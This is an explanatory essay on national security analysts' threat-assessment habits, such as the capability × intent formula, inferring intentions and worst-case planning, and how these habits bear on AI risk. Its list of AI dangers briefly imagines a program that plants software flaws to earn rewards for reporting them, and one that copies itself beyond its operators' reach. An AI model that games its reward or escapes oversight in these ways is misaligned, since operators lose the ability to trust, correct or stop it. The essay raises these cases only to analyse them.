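# How National Security Analysts' Threat-Assessment Habits Shape Their View of Artificial Intelligence

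## What do national security analysts count as a threat?

National security analysts study dangers to a country and advise the officials who must deal with them. American analysts focused mainly on the Soviet Union during the Cold War and now spend much of their time on China. They have also begun to study artificial intelligence (AI) because armed forces and intelligence services use it, and because the United States and China are competing to build the best systems.

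AI is hard for national security analysts to classify because it can cause the same harm with or without an enemy behind it. A rival state could attack a country's power grid with a program that finds flaws in other software and uses them to break into computers. The same program could also bring down the grid without anyone wanting that, because an operator made a mistake or because the program picked up aims in training that its developers never meant to give it. Analysts may see the attack more readily than the unintended blackout because their profession grew up studying rivals. A stronger version of this worry is that their training leads them to treat the danger of AI as danger from China and to neglect danger from AI systems themselves. Judging that claim requires knowing what analysts do day to day and what they mean by "threat".

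### Who the analysts are

The largest group of national security analysts works in the intelligence agencies. Thomas Fingar, who helped reorganise American intelligence analysis after 2005, describes them in the opening chapter of Fischhoff and Chauvin's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011). As of 2008 the agencies had roughly 100,000 employees, about a fifth of them analysts. Some interpret photographs or intercepted signals, some specialise in foreign weapons, and others follow politics and economics abroad. Fingar says their mission is to provide warning, reduce uncertainty and identify opportunities.

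Several well-known intelligence agencies were founded in response to a feared or actual attack. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a study of how intelligence analysts use the concept, gives examples. Britain set up its Secret Service Bureau in 1909 because it feared German invasion and spying. The United States created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, when Pearl Harbor was a recent memory and worry about the Soviet Union was growing, and the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. American law also directs attention abroad. The National Security Act defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or about international terrorism. This definition does not cover a design fault in a Californian company's AI model. Some of what looks like habit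 among analysts may therefore be a division of labour set by Congress.

Defence planners, the second group, work on military staffs and in the Department of Defense, where they decide which forces the country needs and how it would use them. The third group works in think tanks, research organisations that publish arguments about policy, often with government customers in mind. People and ideas move between the three groups. The Federation of American Scientists has quoted a directive in which the Director of National Intelligence said that intelligence agencies will seldom have all the expertise they need, and told them to seek it from universities, businesses and think tanks.

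National security analysts produce intelligence estimates, military plans and policy recommendations, which differ more than outsiders tend to notice. An intelligence estimate is a judgement about what is happening or how likely something is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for estimates. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbids analysts to tailor a judgement to any policy. Analysts who express a probability in words must use a fixed scale, on which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. They must also weigh alternative explanations, especially where an improbable event could have large effects. A military plan sets out what particular units will do if a rival attacks in a particular place, and planners can write one without anybody having judged the attack likely. A policy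 recommendation advises the government on what it ought to do, so it requires a view about costs and values as well as facts.

Suppose the question is whether a rival will use AI to attack the power grid. The estimate might be that an attack within two years is unlikely. The plan would assume the attack has happened and set out who restores power, and in what order. The recommendation might be to spend more on protecting the grid, or to stop the rival from buying advanced chips. Someone who mistakes the plan for an estimate will conclude that officials expect an attack when they have only prepared for one.

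In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a classic think tank recommendation from the Cold War, Albert Wohlstetter argued that two hostile states do not automatically deter each other from attacking just because both have nuclear weapons. He argued that deterrence in the 1960s would take sustained effort and hard choices. The paper also discusses accidental war separately from deliberate attack, so strategists knew the difference between an enemy's decision and a mishap long before it came up again with AI.

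### Capability multiplied by intent

The best-known definition of threat in the field comes from the political scientist J. David Singer, who published it in 1958 in *Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability is what an actor can do, whether or not it wants to. Intent is what it wants or plans to do. Singer's formula has no natural units, but a made-up scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum possible) is enough to show how the multiplication works.

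| Actor | Capability | Intent | Perceived threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong and hostile state | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Strong ally | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile group with no weapons | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Strong state with mild intentions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Weak state, somewhat hostile | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The last column contains two zeros because the formula multiplies capability by intent, so an actor must have both to count as a threat. British nuclear weapons could do the United States terrible harm, but American analysts don't worry about them because they put British intent at zero. Vandepeer quotes the political scientist Richard Betts on the same point: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". If the formula added the two terms instead, the strong ally would score 0.9 and rank as a serious danger.

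Few analysts would treat the bottom two rows alike, even though their results are equal. The strong state could become more dangerous just by changing its intentions, while the weak state would first have to build its capability. This is one reason analysts rely on capability when assessing threats.

The formula describes perceived threat, and both of its terms are estimates, so an error in one can lead analysts to overlook the other. If a state's capability is 0.9 and analysts put its intent at 0 when it is really 0.5, they perceive no threat, although the product should be 0.45.

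Singer had disarmament in mind. *The origin of threat assessment*, by the former defence analyst Greenhough, explains that under the formula, removing either the capability or the intent reduces a perceived threat to zero. Singer proposed removing the capability by having states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. Singer's proposal was never adopted, but the formula became an adage in defence circles.

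Practitioners were already pairing capabilities with intentions before Singer wrote the pairing as a formula. Vandepeer finds it in a 1936 American book on combat intelligence and in the title of a CIA estimate from November 1950, *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. Analysts use the two terms as questions to ask about any actor, and Vandepeer does not suggest that they multiply numbers. Later writers have kept both terms and added opportunity and vulnerability.

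Vandepeer criticizes agencies for taking a frame they had used for states and applying it to terrorists with little examination. A state has an army that analysts can count, but the four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 had home-made explosives and little resembling a military capability that could be measured beforehand. The frame had therefore already proved hard to apply to one kind of non-state threat.

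### Threats and hazards

Singer's formula does not fit floods. A river can destroy a town but has no intent, and entering zero for intent would wrongly imply that the town is safe. Risk managers call this kind of danger a "hazard" rather than a threat.

In its official *Risk Lexicon*, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines a hazard as a "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty", such as a badly maintained storage tank. The lexicon adds that a threat, unlike a hazard, "is directed at an entity, asset, system, network, or geographic area".

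The DHS lexicon's entry for "threat" doesn't quite agree with its note on hazards. The entry defines a threat as any natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity or action with the potential to do harm. An earthquake is therefore a threat under the entry but not under the note. The lexicon also includes an "intentional hazard", such as a cyber attack, which the note seems to rule out.

DHS's instructions for calculating likelihood are clearer than its vocabulary. For a deliberate attack, analysts estimate the likelihood that an adversary will attempt it, based on both intent and capability. For any other hazard, they estimate the likelihood that it will occur. The second calculation omits intent, which is different from setting it to zero. The narrower sense of "threat", possible harm from an actor with both the capability and the intention to cause it, is still worth keeping because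 the remedies differ. A government can deter or negotiate with an enemy, but it can only inspect and repair a leaking tank.

An example DHS uses to teach the method shows how much depends on considering both natural disasters and attacks. A system is damaged if a natural disaster strikes, which has a probability of 0.2, or if an attack succeeds. For an attack to succeed, someone must attempt it (0.05), the guards must fail (0.1) and the security equipment must fail (0.3), which gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0015. The probability of damage from either source is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or 0.2012, compared with 0.2 from a disaster alone. An analyst who studied only the attack would have dealt with less than one percent of the danger. These numbers are made up for teaching, and with others the attack would be the larger risk, so analysts need to estimate both to find out which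 is larger.

Intelligence agencies do sometimes study hazards, meaning dangers that no one intends. Fingar recounts that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the meaning of "national security" widened to include infectious disease, energy and global finance. In 2003 the National Intelligence Council published a report titled *SARS: Down But Still a Threat*. Such work counts against any simple claim that analysts recognize a danger only when an enemy is behind it. Analysts took up the new subjects when officials asked them to, but members of the congressional committees that oversee intelligence questioned whether the agencies should spend resources on them.

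The two kinds of danger can also come from the same country. Fingar gives the example of illicit Chinese sales of ingredients for chemical weapons. American policymakers changed their approach once they understood that the problem was partly the Chinese government's limited ability to enforce its own export rules. The sales were dangerous whatever the cause, but pressing Beijing to change its policy would not have fixed weak enforcement.

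### Three habits

Three habits shape how analysts assess threats, and each, as they ordinarily practise it, requires a rival. The first is to judge a rival more by its capabilities than by its stated intentions. The second is worst-case planning, which means preparing for the most damaging thing a rival could plausibly do, even if it is not the most likely. This comes more naturally to planners than to intelligence analysts, and Fingar remarks that insight into how foreign leaders think is often more useful to officials than speculation about worst cases. The third is net assessment, a long-range comparison of two competitors' strengths, weaknesses and trends, in which analysts examine their own side as well as the other.

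### The kinds of danger from AI

Much of the debate about AI and security concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The label is relative, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Whether a frontier model counts as AGI depends on how wide a range the definition requires.

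Five kinds of danger come up again and again, and the program that breaks into computers can illustrate all of them.

- Hostile use by a state. A government's intelligence service points the program at another country's power grid.
- Misuse by others. A criminal gang or a terrorist group does the same. Here AI may supply a capability that the group lacked: if intent stays at 0.8 while capability rises from 0.05 to 0.5, Singer's product goes from 0.04 to 0.4.
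- Accident. An engineer testing the program types in the wrong address, and it shuts down a hospital's computers.
- Misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. The developers reward the program for every flaw it reports, and it learns to plant flaws so that it can report them. Nothing has broken. The program is competently doing the wrong thing.
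- Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The program has copied itself onto machines that its operators cannot reach.

These kinds of threat overlap. Loss of control can have several causes, including misalignment, and a government that uses AI against a rival may be unable to call the system back. Accidents and misalignment can also begin in a country's own laboratories, perhaps in a system it rushed to build because a rival was building one. The DHS category of "self-imposed" risk would cover this, since it refers to harm from the unintended consequences of a strategy adopted in response to another danger.

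Hostile use and misuse are threats in the narrow sense, and an accident is a hazard. Misalignment is harder to classify. DHS describes tornadoes and technological failures as "non-adaptive" risks because they do not change in response to countermeasures. An adversary does adapt, and may respond to barriers around one building by attacking the one next door. A capable misaligned system might likewise work around a safeguard that blocked its aim, although no hostile government or group had sent it. DHS defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". People disagree about whether a machine can have either, so it is unclear whether analysts would say such a system has intent.

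## Why do analysts judge a rival by its capabilities?

Analysts rely more on capability than on intent, the other term in Singer's formula, because capability is usually easier to estimate. Satellite photographs can show a tank regiment, but not what a president plans to do with it.

Judging a rival by its capabilities can mean two things that are easy to confuse. A planner may prepare for whatever the rival's forces could do, without forming an opinion about what the rival wants. An analyst may instead infer the rival's intentions from its forces, reasoning that a state with so many missiles must intend to use them.

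### Why intentions are hard to know

In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep the plans secret and can lie if pressed. He adds that governments have reasons to mislead. One planning an attack may act peacefully so that its victim does not prepare, and a peaceful one may act aggressively to scare off attackers.

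Rosato thinks future intentions are an even bigger problem. New leaders come to power, and leaders can change their minds for many reasons, including a new technology or a shift in the balance of power. There may not even be a settled plan to discover. The CIA's *Prediction of Soviet Intentions* compares Soviet military decisions with the Five Year Plan, which officials fought over for months or years and kept altering after they adopted it. A spy who stole such a plan might have learned only what Moscow intended at the time.

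Armed forces change more slowly than intentions and are harder to hide. They take years to build, occupy bases that satellites can find, and have to hold exercises. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their rivals' intentions, quotes former CIA head George Tenet as saying that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". From the mid-1960s, for example, the United States knew roughly how many warheads the Soviets had and where they were, but not why the Soviets wanted so many.

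Intentions can change faster than military forces, so a country that needs ten years to build a defence can't wait for a friendly neighbour to turn hostile before it starts. This justifies preparing for what the neighbour could do, but it isn't evidence that the neighbour is hostile.

### Does uncertainty mean assuming the worst?

John Mearsheimer, the best-known defender of the strong view, holds that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions. He starts from anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority stands above states to protect them. In an interview in *Conversations in International Relations*, he disagrees with Kenneth Waltz, who had derived competition between states from anarchy and the wish to survive. Mearsheimer says these two assumptions lead to competition only if states can also never be certain what others intend. His argument therefore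 depends heavily on how uncertain states really are. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still calls great power competition endemic to the modern system of states.

Rosato argues that states cannot reliably infer a rival's intentions from indirect evidence. Knowing that a rival is a democracy does not help, he says, because democratic leaders can persuade their publics to support war. Arms cuts would be informative, but great powers rarely make them because they fear becoming vulnerable. Buying only defensive weapons does not signal intentions either, because states have been unable to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 showed. Membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations proved little because neither could punish a great power that broke the rules. Past behaviour is a guide only while the leader,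 the goals and the circumstances stay the same. Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise.

Rosato moves too quickly from uncertainty about a rival's intentions to the conclusion that the rival is dangerous. A government that puts the chance of hostility at 5 percent and one that puts it at 60 percent are both uncertain, but they would sensibly spend very different amounts on defence. He makes a good case that governments can't be certain, but he also has to show that no evidence could lower their estimate enough to matter.

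Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd were among the four scholars who replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Both have written at length about costly signals, which are actions that use up resources a state cannot recover or that limit what it can do later. A promise of peace does neither, so a state planning an attack would make one too. It would be much less willing to let foreign inspectors watch it destroy the missiles it planned to use.

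Glaser applies the idea to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A build-up can convince a neighbour that the state wants more than security, while a verified limit on offensive weapons can reassure it. In Kydd's mathematical model of an arms race, a build-up raises fear even among unbiased observers. Some states that want only security show this by holding back, and they are most likely to do so if they are weak or if an arms race would cost them a lot. Kydd argues that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev won American cooperation only by making sacrifices such as withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and eastern Europe.

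Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, criticised how analysts inferred intentions from weapons. In a 1978 article he listed ten fallacies in estimating a rival's intentions or assigning intentions to it without direct evidence. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005) revisits the list, which includes the belief that the Soviet Union had more weapons than it needed for deterrence. That belief depends on how many weapons an outsider thinks deterrence requires. Soviet planners who feared losing most of their missiles in a surprise attack would have wanted more.

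In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a later history of the CIA's work, Garthoff recalls that analysts constantly made judgements about Soviet intentions but more often assumed them than argued for them. They put virtually all their effort into assessing capabilities. With rare exceptions, they also failed to consider that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. This omission makes a build-up look more aggressive than it may be.

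Paying more attention to a rival's intentions can make analysts more alarmed. In 1976 the CIA invited a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its estimates of Soviet strategy. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of the panel's report. Team B accused the official estimators of mirror imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks and chooses as you would. The panel argued that Americans saw nuclear weapons as a way to prevent war and had ignored the possibility that Soviet leaders seriously believed they could fight and win one.

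### How much does a build-up reveal?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much an analyst should learn from a rival's military build-up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is hostile, and then sees it expand its forces. The probability of such an expansion is 90 percent for hostile states and 80 percent for other states, which also have enemies to fear.

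Chance that the rival is hostile = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or about 33 percent

In a hypothetical group of 100 such rivals, 30 are hostile, and 27 of those build up their forces. Of the 70 that are not hostile, 56 also build up. An analyst who sees a rival arming is therefore looking at one of 83 states, 27 of which are hostile. The build-up raises the estimated chance of hostility only from 30 percent to about 33 percent, because most rivals build up whether or not they are hostile.

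Other observations can be much more informative. Each row below starts again from 30 percent.

| What the analyst sees | Probability if hostile | Probability if not hostile | New chance that the rival is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A promise of peace | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% |
| A general build-up | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
| No build-up | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Withdrawal from occupied territory | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8% |
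| A fleet of landing craft opposite a neighbour's coast | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72% |

How informative a withdrawal is depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not their size. Rosato may be right that great powers rarely make large concessions, but if the probabilities of withdrawal were 0.01 and 0.05 instead of 0.1 and 0.5, a withdrawal would be ten times rarer and just as informative.

The example also shows how an analyst can count the same build-up twice. Suppose the rival's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on the scale used earlier for Singer's formula, and use the chance of hostility as the measure of intent. The perceived threat rises from 0.15 to about 0.29. Nearly all of that increase comes from capability, and the analyst is right to report it. But the analyst would be wrong to raise the estimate of intent sharply as well because of the same weapons.

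Repetition can mislead in a similar way. An analyst who treated ten years of build-up as ten separate pieces of evidence would raise the estimate from 30 percent to 58 percent. That would be correct only if each year's decision were independent, but a state that had defensive reasons to arm in the first year probably still has them in the tenth.

Investment in artificial intelligence reveals even less about a state's intent than a general build-up does, because AI is a general-purpose technology, useful to hospitals and factories as well as armies, and almost any state that can afford it will want it. Suppose hostile states invest in AI with probability 0.99 and others with probability 0.98. An analyst who thinks a rival is 30 percent likely to be hostile should raise that estimate only to 30.2 percent after seeing it invest. Private companies also do much of the work, and CSET, a think tank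 at Georgetown University, points out that their motives may differ from those of their governments, so knowing why a company built a data centre may not reveal what the state wants. A military unit training a model on the control software of another country's power grid would reveal far more about intent. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* urges policymakers to use costly signals for AI, such as pledges that would damage their reputation or finances if they broke them.

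AI is also harder to count than missiles. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose performance surprised American observers in January 2025. They argue that small shifts in money, talent or supplies can produce breakthroughs that traditional intelligence on governments misses. An analyst who judges a rival's AI by capability alone therefore has a less reliable count than with missiles, and can infer less from that count about the rival's intent.

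### How agencies have read intentions in practice

Yarhi-Milo's study is the most direct evidence on how intelligence organisations have judged rivals. She classified the intentions that observers attributed to a rival as expansionist, opportunistic or status quo, and compared three explanations of how the observers reached their view.

- The capabilities thesis holds that observers infer intentions from a rival's military power, especially from large changes in it.
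- The behaviour thesis holds that they look at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a weaker state, withdrawing from one, or signing an arms control treaty.
- The selective attention thesis, her own, holds that it depends on who is looking. Political leaders trust vivid information, such as their impressions from meetings, and evidence that fits their existing beliefs. Intelligence organisations rely on what they know best, which is usually the rival's military inventory.

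She tested these explanations on American views of the Soviet Union in 1977–80 and 1985–88, and on British views of Nazi Germany in 1934–39. She checked whether people's judgements changed when a rival's forces or behaviour changed, and what evidence they cited for those judgements. Her sources were more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. For the American agencies she used National Intelligence Estimates, their most authoritative joint judgements. For Britain she used mainly reports by the Chiefs of Staff, who combined the work of the three military intelligence services.

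Soviet forces were growing while Jimmy Carter was president, but neither he nor his two main advisers treated this growth as their main evidence of Soviet intentions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw Soviet intervention in Ethiopia as part of a larger design. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw it as opportunism, and he still viewed Soviet behavior that way after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The invasion did change Carter's mind, partly because he felt that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had personally betrayed him.

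The intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves too. The CIA and the State Department's analysts considered the Soviets opportunistic, while the military agencies considered them expansionist. But all of them based their arguments on Soviet military strength, and the agencies that rated it higher expected more aggression.

Leaders and intelligence agencies disagreed most under Ronald Reagan. By mid-1988 Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz had concluded that Soviet aims had changed. They cited the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's political reforms, and Reagan also gave great weight to his four summit meetings with Gorbachev. The same events did not persuade Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defence secretary, so even signals that require large sacrifices do not convince everyone. The agencies treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics and did not revise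 their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. In an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on western Europe.

In the 1930s the British Chiefs of Staff judged the likelihood of war largely from the pace of German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain relied instead on his meetings with Hitler, and wrote in September 1938 that Hitler gave him the impression of a man who would keep his word. He gave up that belief only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March. The British case is weaker evidence about intelligence organisations in general, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job and the Chiefs of Staff seldom discussed intentions.

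Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention in all three cases. Analysts did estimate intentions, but inferred them largely from military inventories. Their reasoning was sometimes circular, in that they projected future Soviet forces by assuming something about Soviet intentions, then used the projected forces as evidence of those intentions. Yarhi-Milo explains why analysts relied on inventories by pointing to how their agencies are organised. Agencies spend most of their resources tracking weapons, so knowledge of weapons is what they can offer when officials ask what a rival wants.

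She did not test whether the agencies or the leaders were right, which would have required establishing what Nazi and Soviet leaders really intended. She notes that American agencies overestimated Soviet forces in the 1980s and that this helped lead them to overstate Soviet hostility, but she did not measure how often each method succeeds. Her study also gives no reason to prefer the leaders' method, since Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their personal impressions and Hitler deceived Chamberlain. All three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, so they may not show how Chinese analysts, for instance, judge the United States.

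### The Yom Kippur War

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had seen the forces gathering and understood fairly well what they could do. It discounted the threat because it trusted a theory about Egypt's intentions, which Israelis later called "the conception".

According to the conception, Israeli military intelligence's theory, Egypt wanted to reconquer much of Sinai but would not start a war until it had advanced strike aircraft or missiles to offset the Israeli air force. Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory was based on good intelligence, and events had seemed to confirm it several times. But during 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided on a smaller war, in which he would use the weapons he already had to seize a limited part of Sinai under cover of improved air defences, and so force negotiations over the rest. Israeli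 military intelligence did not notice the change.

Israel had many warnings. King Hussein of Jordan told its prime minister weeks in advance that an attack was planned. Intercepted messages showed that Soviet advisers' families were leaving Syria, and observers saw both armies deploying along the borders. The night before the attack, a highly placed Egyptian source warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Military intelligence leaders still held to the conception a few hours before the start of the war, which killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers.

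Defenders of judging by capability can fairly cite Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel, because the troops massed on the border were a better guide than analysts' theory about Sadat. But that theory also came from reasoning about capabilities. Egypt lacked the aircraft for the war analysts imagined it wanted, so they concluded that it would not attack. The British Chiefs of Staff had similarly judged that Germany would not risk a war it was not ready for. Inferring a rival's intentions from its weapons can therefore make analysts complacent as well as alarmed.

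The failure pushed Israeli military intelligence towards the opposite mistake. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, the directorate still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, one of its later directors, said in 2013 that it had concentrated on capabilities because it feared misjudging intentions again.

JISS's *Behavior Over Mind*, by the retired Israeli colonel Gabi Siboni and the security specialist Ivan Barbato, proposes a middle course. Analysts would start with costly behaviour that is hard to reverse, then test any theory of intentions against it. Their best example is Russia's build-up around Ukraine in late 2021 and early 2022. Moscow denied planning to invade, but it moved fuel, ammunition and medical supplies forward and kept its units in place. As with the landing craft in the table, a state has little reason to pay for such preparations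 if it has no plan to attack.

Bick and Potter think analysts should consider a rival's public statements as well as its capabilities. They accept that favouring observable capabilities was often rational, since leaders bluff and analysts have limited time. But they argue that Vladimir Putin had described his aims in Ukraine for years, and that American officials discounted this before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. His statements were much less reliable about timing, and days before the full invasion in 2022 he told the German chancellor that he would pull back troops.

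## When does planning for the worst case make sense?

A government can rarely be sure whether or when a rival will attack, so its planners must decide which attacks to prepare for. American officers learn to do this by writing out what the enemy might do. Military manuals call each possibility a course of action, and intelligence staffs usually describe at least two: the most likely, which is what they expect the enemy to do, and the most dangerous, which is whatever the enemy is able to do that would hurt the officers' own force most.

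Suppose a battalion is defending a town beside a river. Its intelligence staff estimates a 70 percent chance that the enemy will come down the main road, and a 10 percent chance that it will cross the river at night and cut the town off from its supplies. The commander puts most of her troops on the road. She also posts a few soldiers at the crossing, keeps a reserve that can reach the river within an hour, and asks to be told at once if anyone sees the enemy moving bridging equipment. These steps prepare her for the worst case without weakening the road's defense much, and she still considers the night crossing unlikely. If she planned only for the crossing, she would leave the road open, and the enemy would probably attack that way.

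### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule helps planners decide how much an unlikely danger deserves. They should take a precaution when

probability of the danger × loss if it happens > cost of the precaution

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 1 percent. At 3 percent, the expected loss is 3, so spending 1 to avoid it makes sense. At 0.5 percent, the expected loss is only 0.5, and the money would do more good elsewhere. An analyst can therefore call an attack very unlikely while a planner spends heavily to prevent it, and both can be right. The same rule applies to dangers that don't involve an enemy, such as floods and, in principle, AI systems that go wrong.

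This version assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents only half of the expected loss, the threshold doubles to 2 percent.

A more serious weakness is that planners can always imagine a larger loss. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent, and if it is a million, the threshold is one in a million. Nobody can estimate the probability of political events that finely. The lowest band on the scale that American intelligence analysts must use runs from 1 to 5 percent. Below that, the decision depends only on the size of the imagined disaster, and a precaution against almost any disaster passes the test. If a government can't afford all of these precautions, it has to rank them by how much expected loss each one prevents for its cost, so it still needs some idea of the probabilities.

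The rule also fails if planners leave out the harm that a precaution can do. Suppose that mobilising the army costs 1 and has a 2 percent chance of starting a war that costs 100. The expected cost of mobilising is then 3, which raises the threshold from 1 percent to 3 percent. A government that still uses the 1 percent threshold and mobilises at a 2 percent chance of attack leaves itself worse off. Assuming the worst gives no answer when acting and waiting could both end in catastrophe.

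*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* deals with the harder case in which nobody can assign a probability. Officials may then be tempted to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The paper warns that this causes serious problems if removing the worst case brings high costs and risks, gives up large benefits, or creates new risks that are themselves uncertain.

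Preparing for a single great danger can leave a government with less attention for others. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025), Shmuel Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, describes how the United States made the Soviet Union its main intelligence target from 1950 and paid universities to teach Russian and study the country. He thinks this all-encompassing focus kept attention from other emerging threats. When al-Qaeda attacked in September 2001, most Western agencies lacked the linguists and cultural experts they needed to understand it.

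### The one percent doctrine

In late 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney reacted by saying that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain.

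Cheney's doctrine resembles the decision rule but allows a far larger response. If a possible loss is 100 and its probability is 1 percent, the rule justifies spending up to 1 to prevent it, while the doctrine justifies spending up to 100 because it treats the danger as certain.

Cheney was right that a small chance of a nuclear attack calls for urgent action. If a bomb in an American city would kill 200,000 people, a one percent chance amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, about two-thirds of the number killed on September 11. That would justify questioning the scientists, tracing their contacts and guarding nuclear material, but not a war likely to kill 50,000 people.

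The doctrine also weakens the case for finding out more. If a government will respond the same way to a 1 percent danger and a 60 percent danger, it gains little by learning which one it faces. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the security technologist Bruce Schneier similarly complains that people who treat the worst outcome as a certainty substitute imagination and fear for risk analysis. An enemy can exploit worst-case thinking. The newsletter essay *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* points out that a rumour or a planted document costs very little and may provoke an extremely expensive response.

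### Why assuming the worst does not prevent surprise

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts concluded that worst-case analysis does not cure intelligence failure. He argued that some failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct warnings, and that the usual remedies are either impractical or create new problems. Trujillo (2012) summarises Betts's objection to assuming the worst in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* When an agency treats every threat as serious, all threats look equal, so officials become less sensitive to the real ones and the country pays for many precautions it did not need.

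Israel's experience in 1973 illustrates the loss of sensitivity. Betts notes that Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely in May than in October, when it came. When no war broke out in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had challenged. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, and in October, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues.

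A correct warning can look like a false alarm. Betts cites the point that an attacker may cancel its plans because the defender has detected them. Steady reassurance can also look better than it is. He repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was wrong only twice.

Career concerns also affect how often analysts warn. As Trujillo explains Betts's view, a failure is visible and measurable, while the many disasters that agencies help to prevent go uncounted. An analyst who wants to avoid blame has a reason to warn too often, because a missed attack leads to victims and a public inquiry, while the expense of an unnecessary precaution usually draws little notice. But false warnings can do lasting harm. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists needless mobilisation and, perhaps worse, damage to a country's international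 credibility. During tense periods of the Cold War, one of the most important things American intelligence agencies could tell a president was that no attack was coming that day.

The incentive to warn, however, depends on which mistake an agency was last blamed for. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before September 11, then for inferring too much from the evidence on Iraq. An agency that has missed an attack lowers its threshold for warnings and issues more false alarms. When critics complain about the false alarms, it raises the threshold and becomes more likely to miss the next attack. Neither change makes its analysts better at telling real dangers from false ones.

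An invented example shows why the choice of warning threshold matters. Two analysts of about equal skill examine 1,000 worrying situations, 10 of which will lead to an attack. Each warning triggers a precaution that costs 1 unit and stops the attack if there is one.

| | Reluctant to warn | Quick to warn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks caught | 5 | 9 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 20 | 200 |
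| Total cost if a missed attack costs 100 | 525 | 309 |
| Total cost if a missed attack costs 20 | 125 | 229 |

When a missed attack counts as a loss of 100, the country does better with the analyst who is quick to warn, even though more than 95 percent of that analyst's warnings are false. The reluctant analyst is the better choice when the loss is 20. Betts's objection can reverse the first result. If 200 false alarms lead officials to ignore half of the warnings at random, the total loss with the quick analyst rises from 309 to about 655, compared with 525 for the reluctant analyst.

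### Estimates that were too high

American analysts and advisers have badly overestimated rivals' weapons several times.

| Episode | What they expected or believed | What was true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bomber gap, mid-1950s | Roughly 500 to 800 Soviet long-range bombers by about 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Missile gap, February 1960 | 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961 | Fewer than ten |
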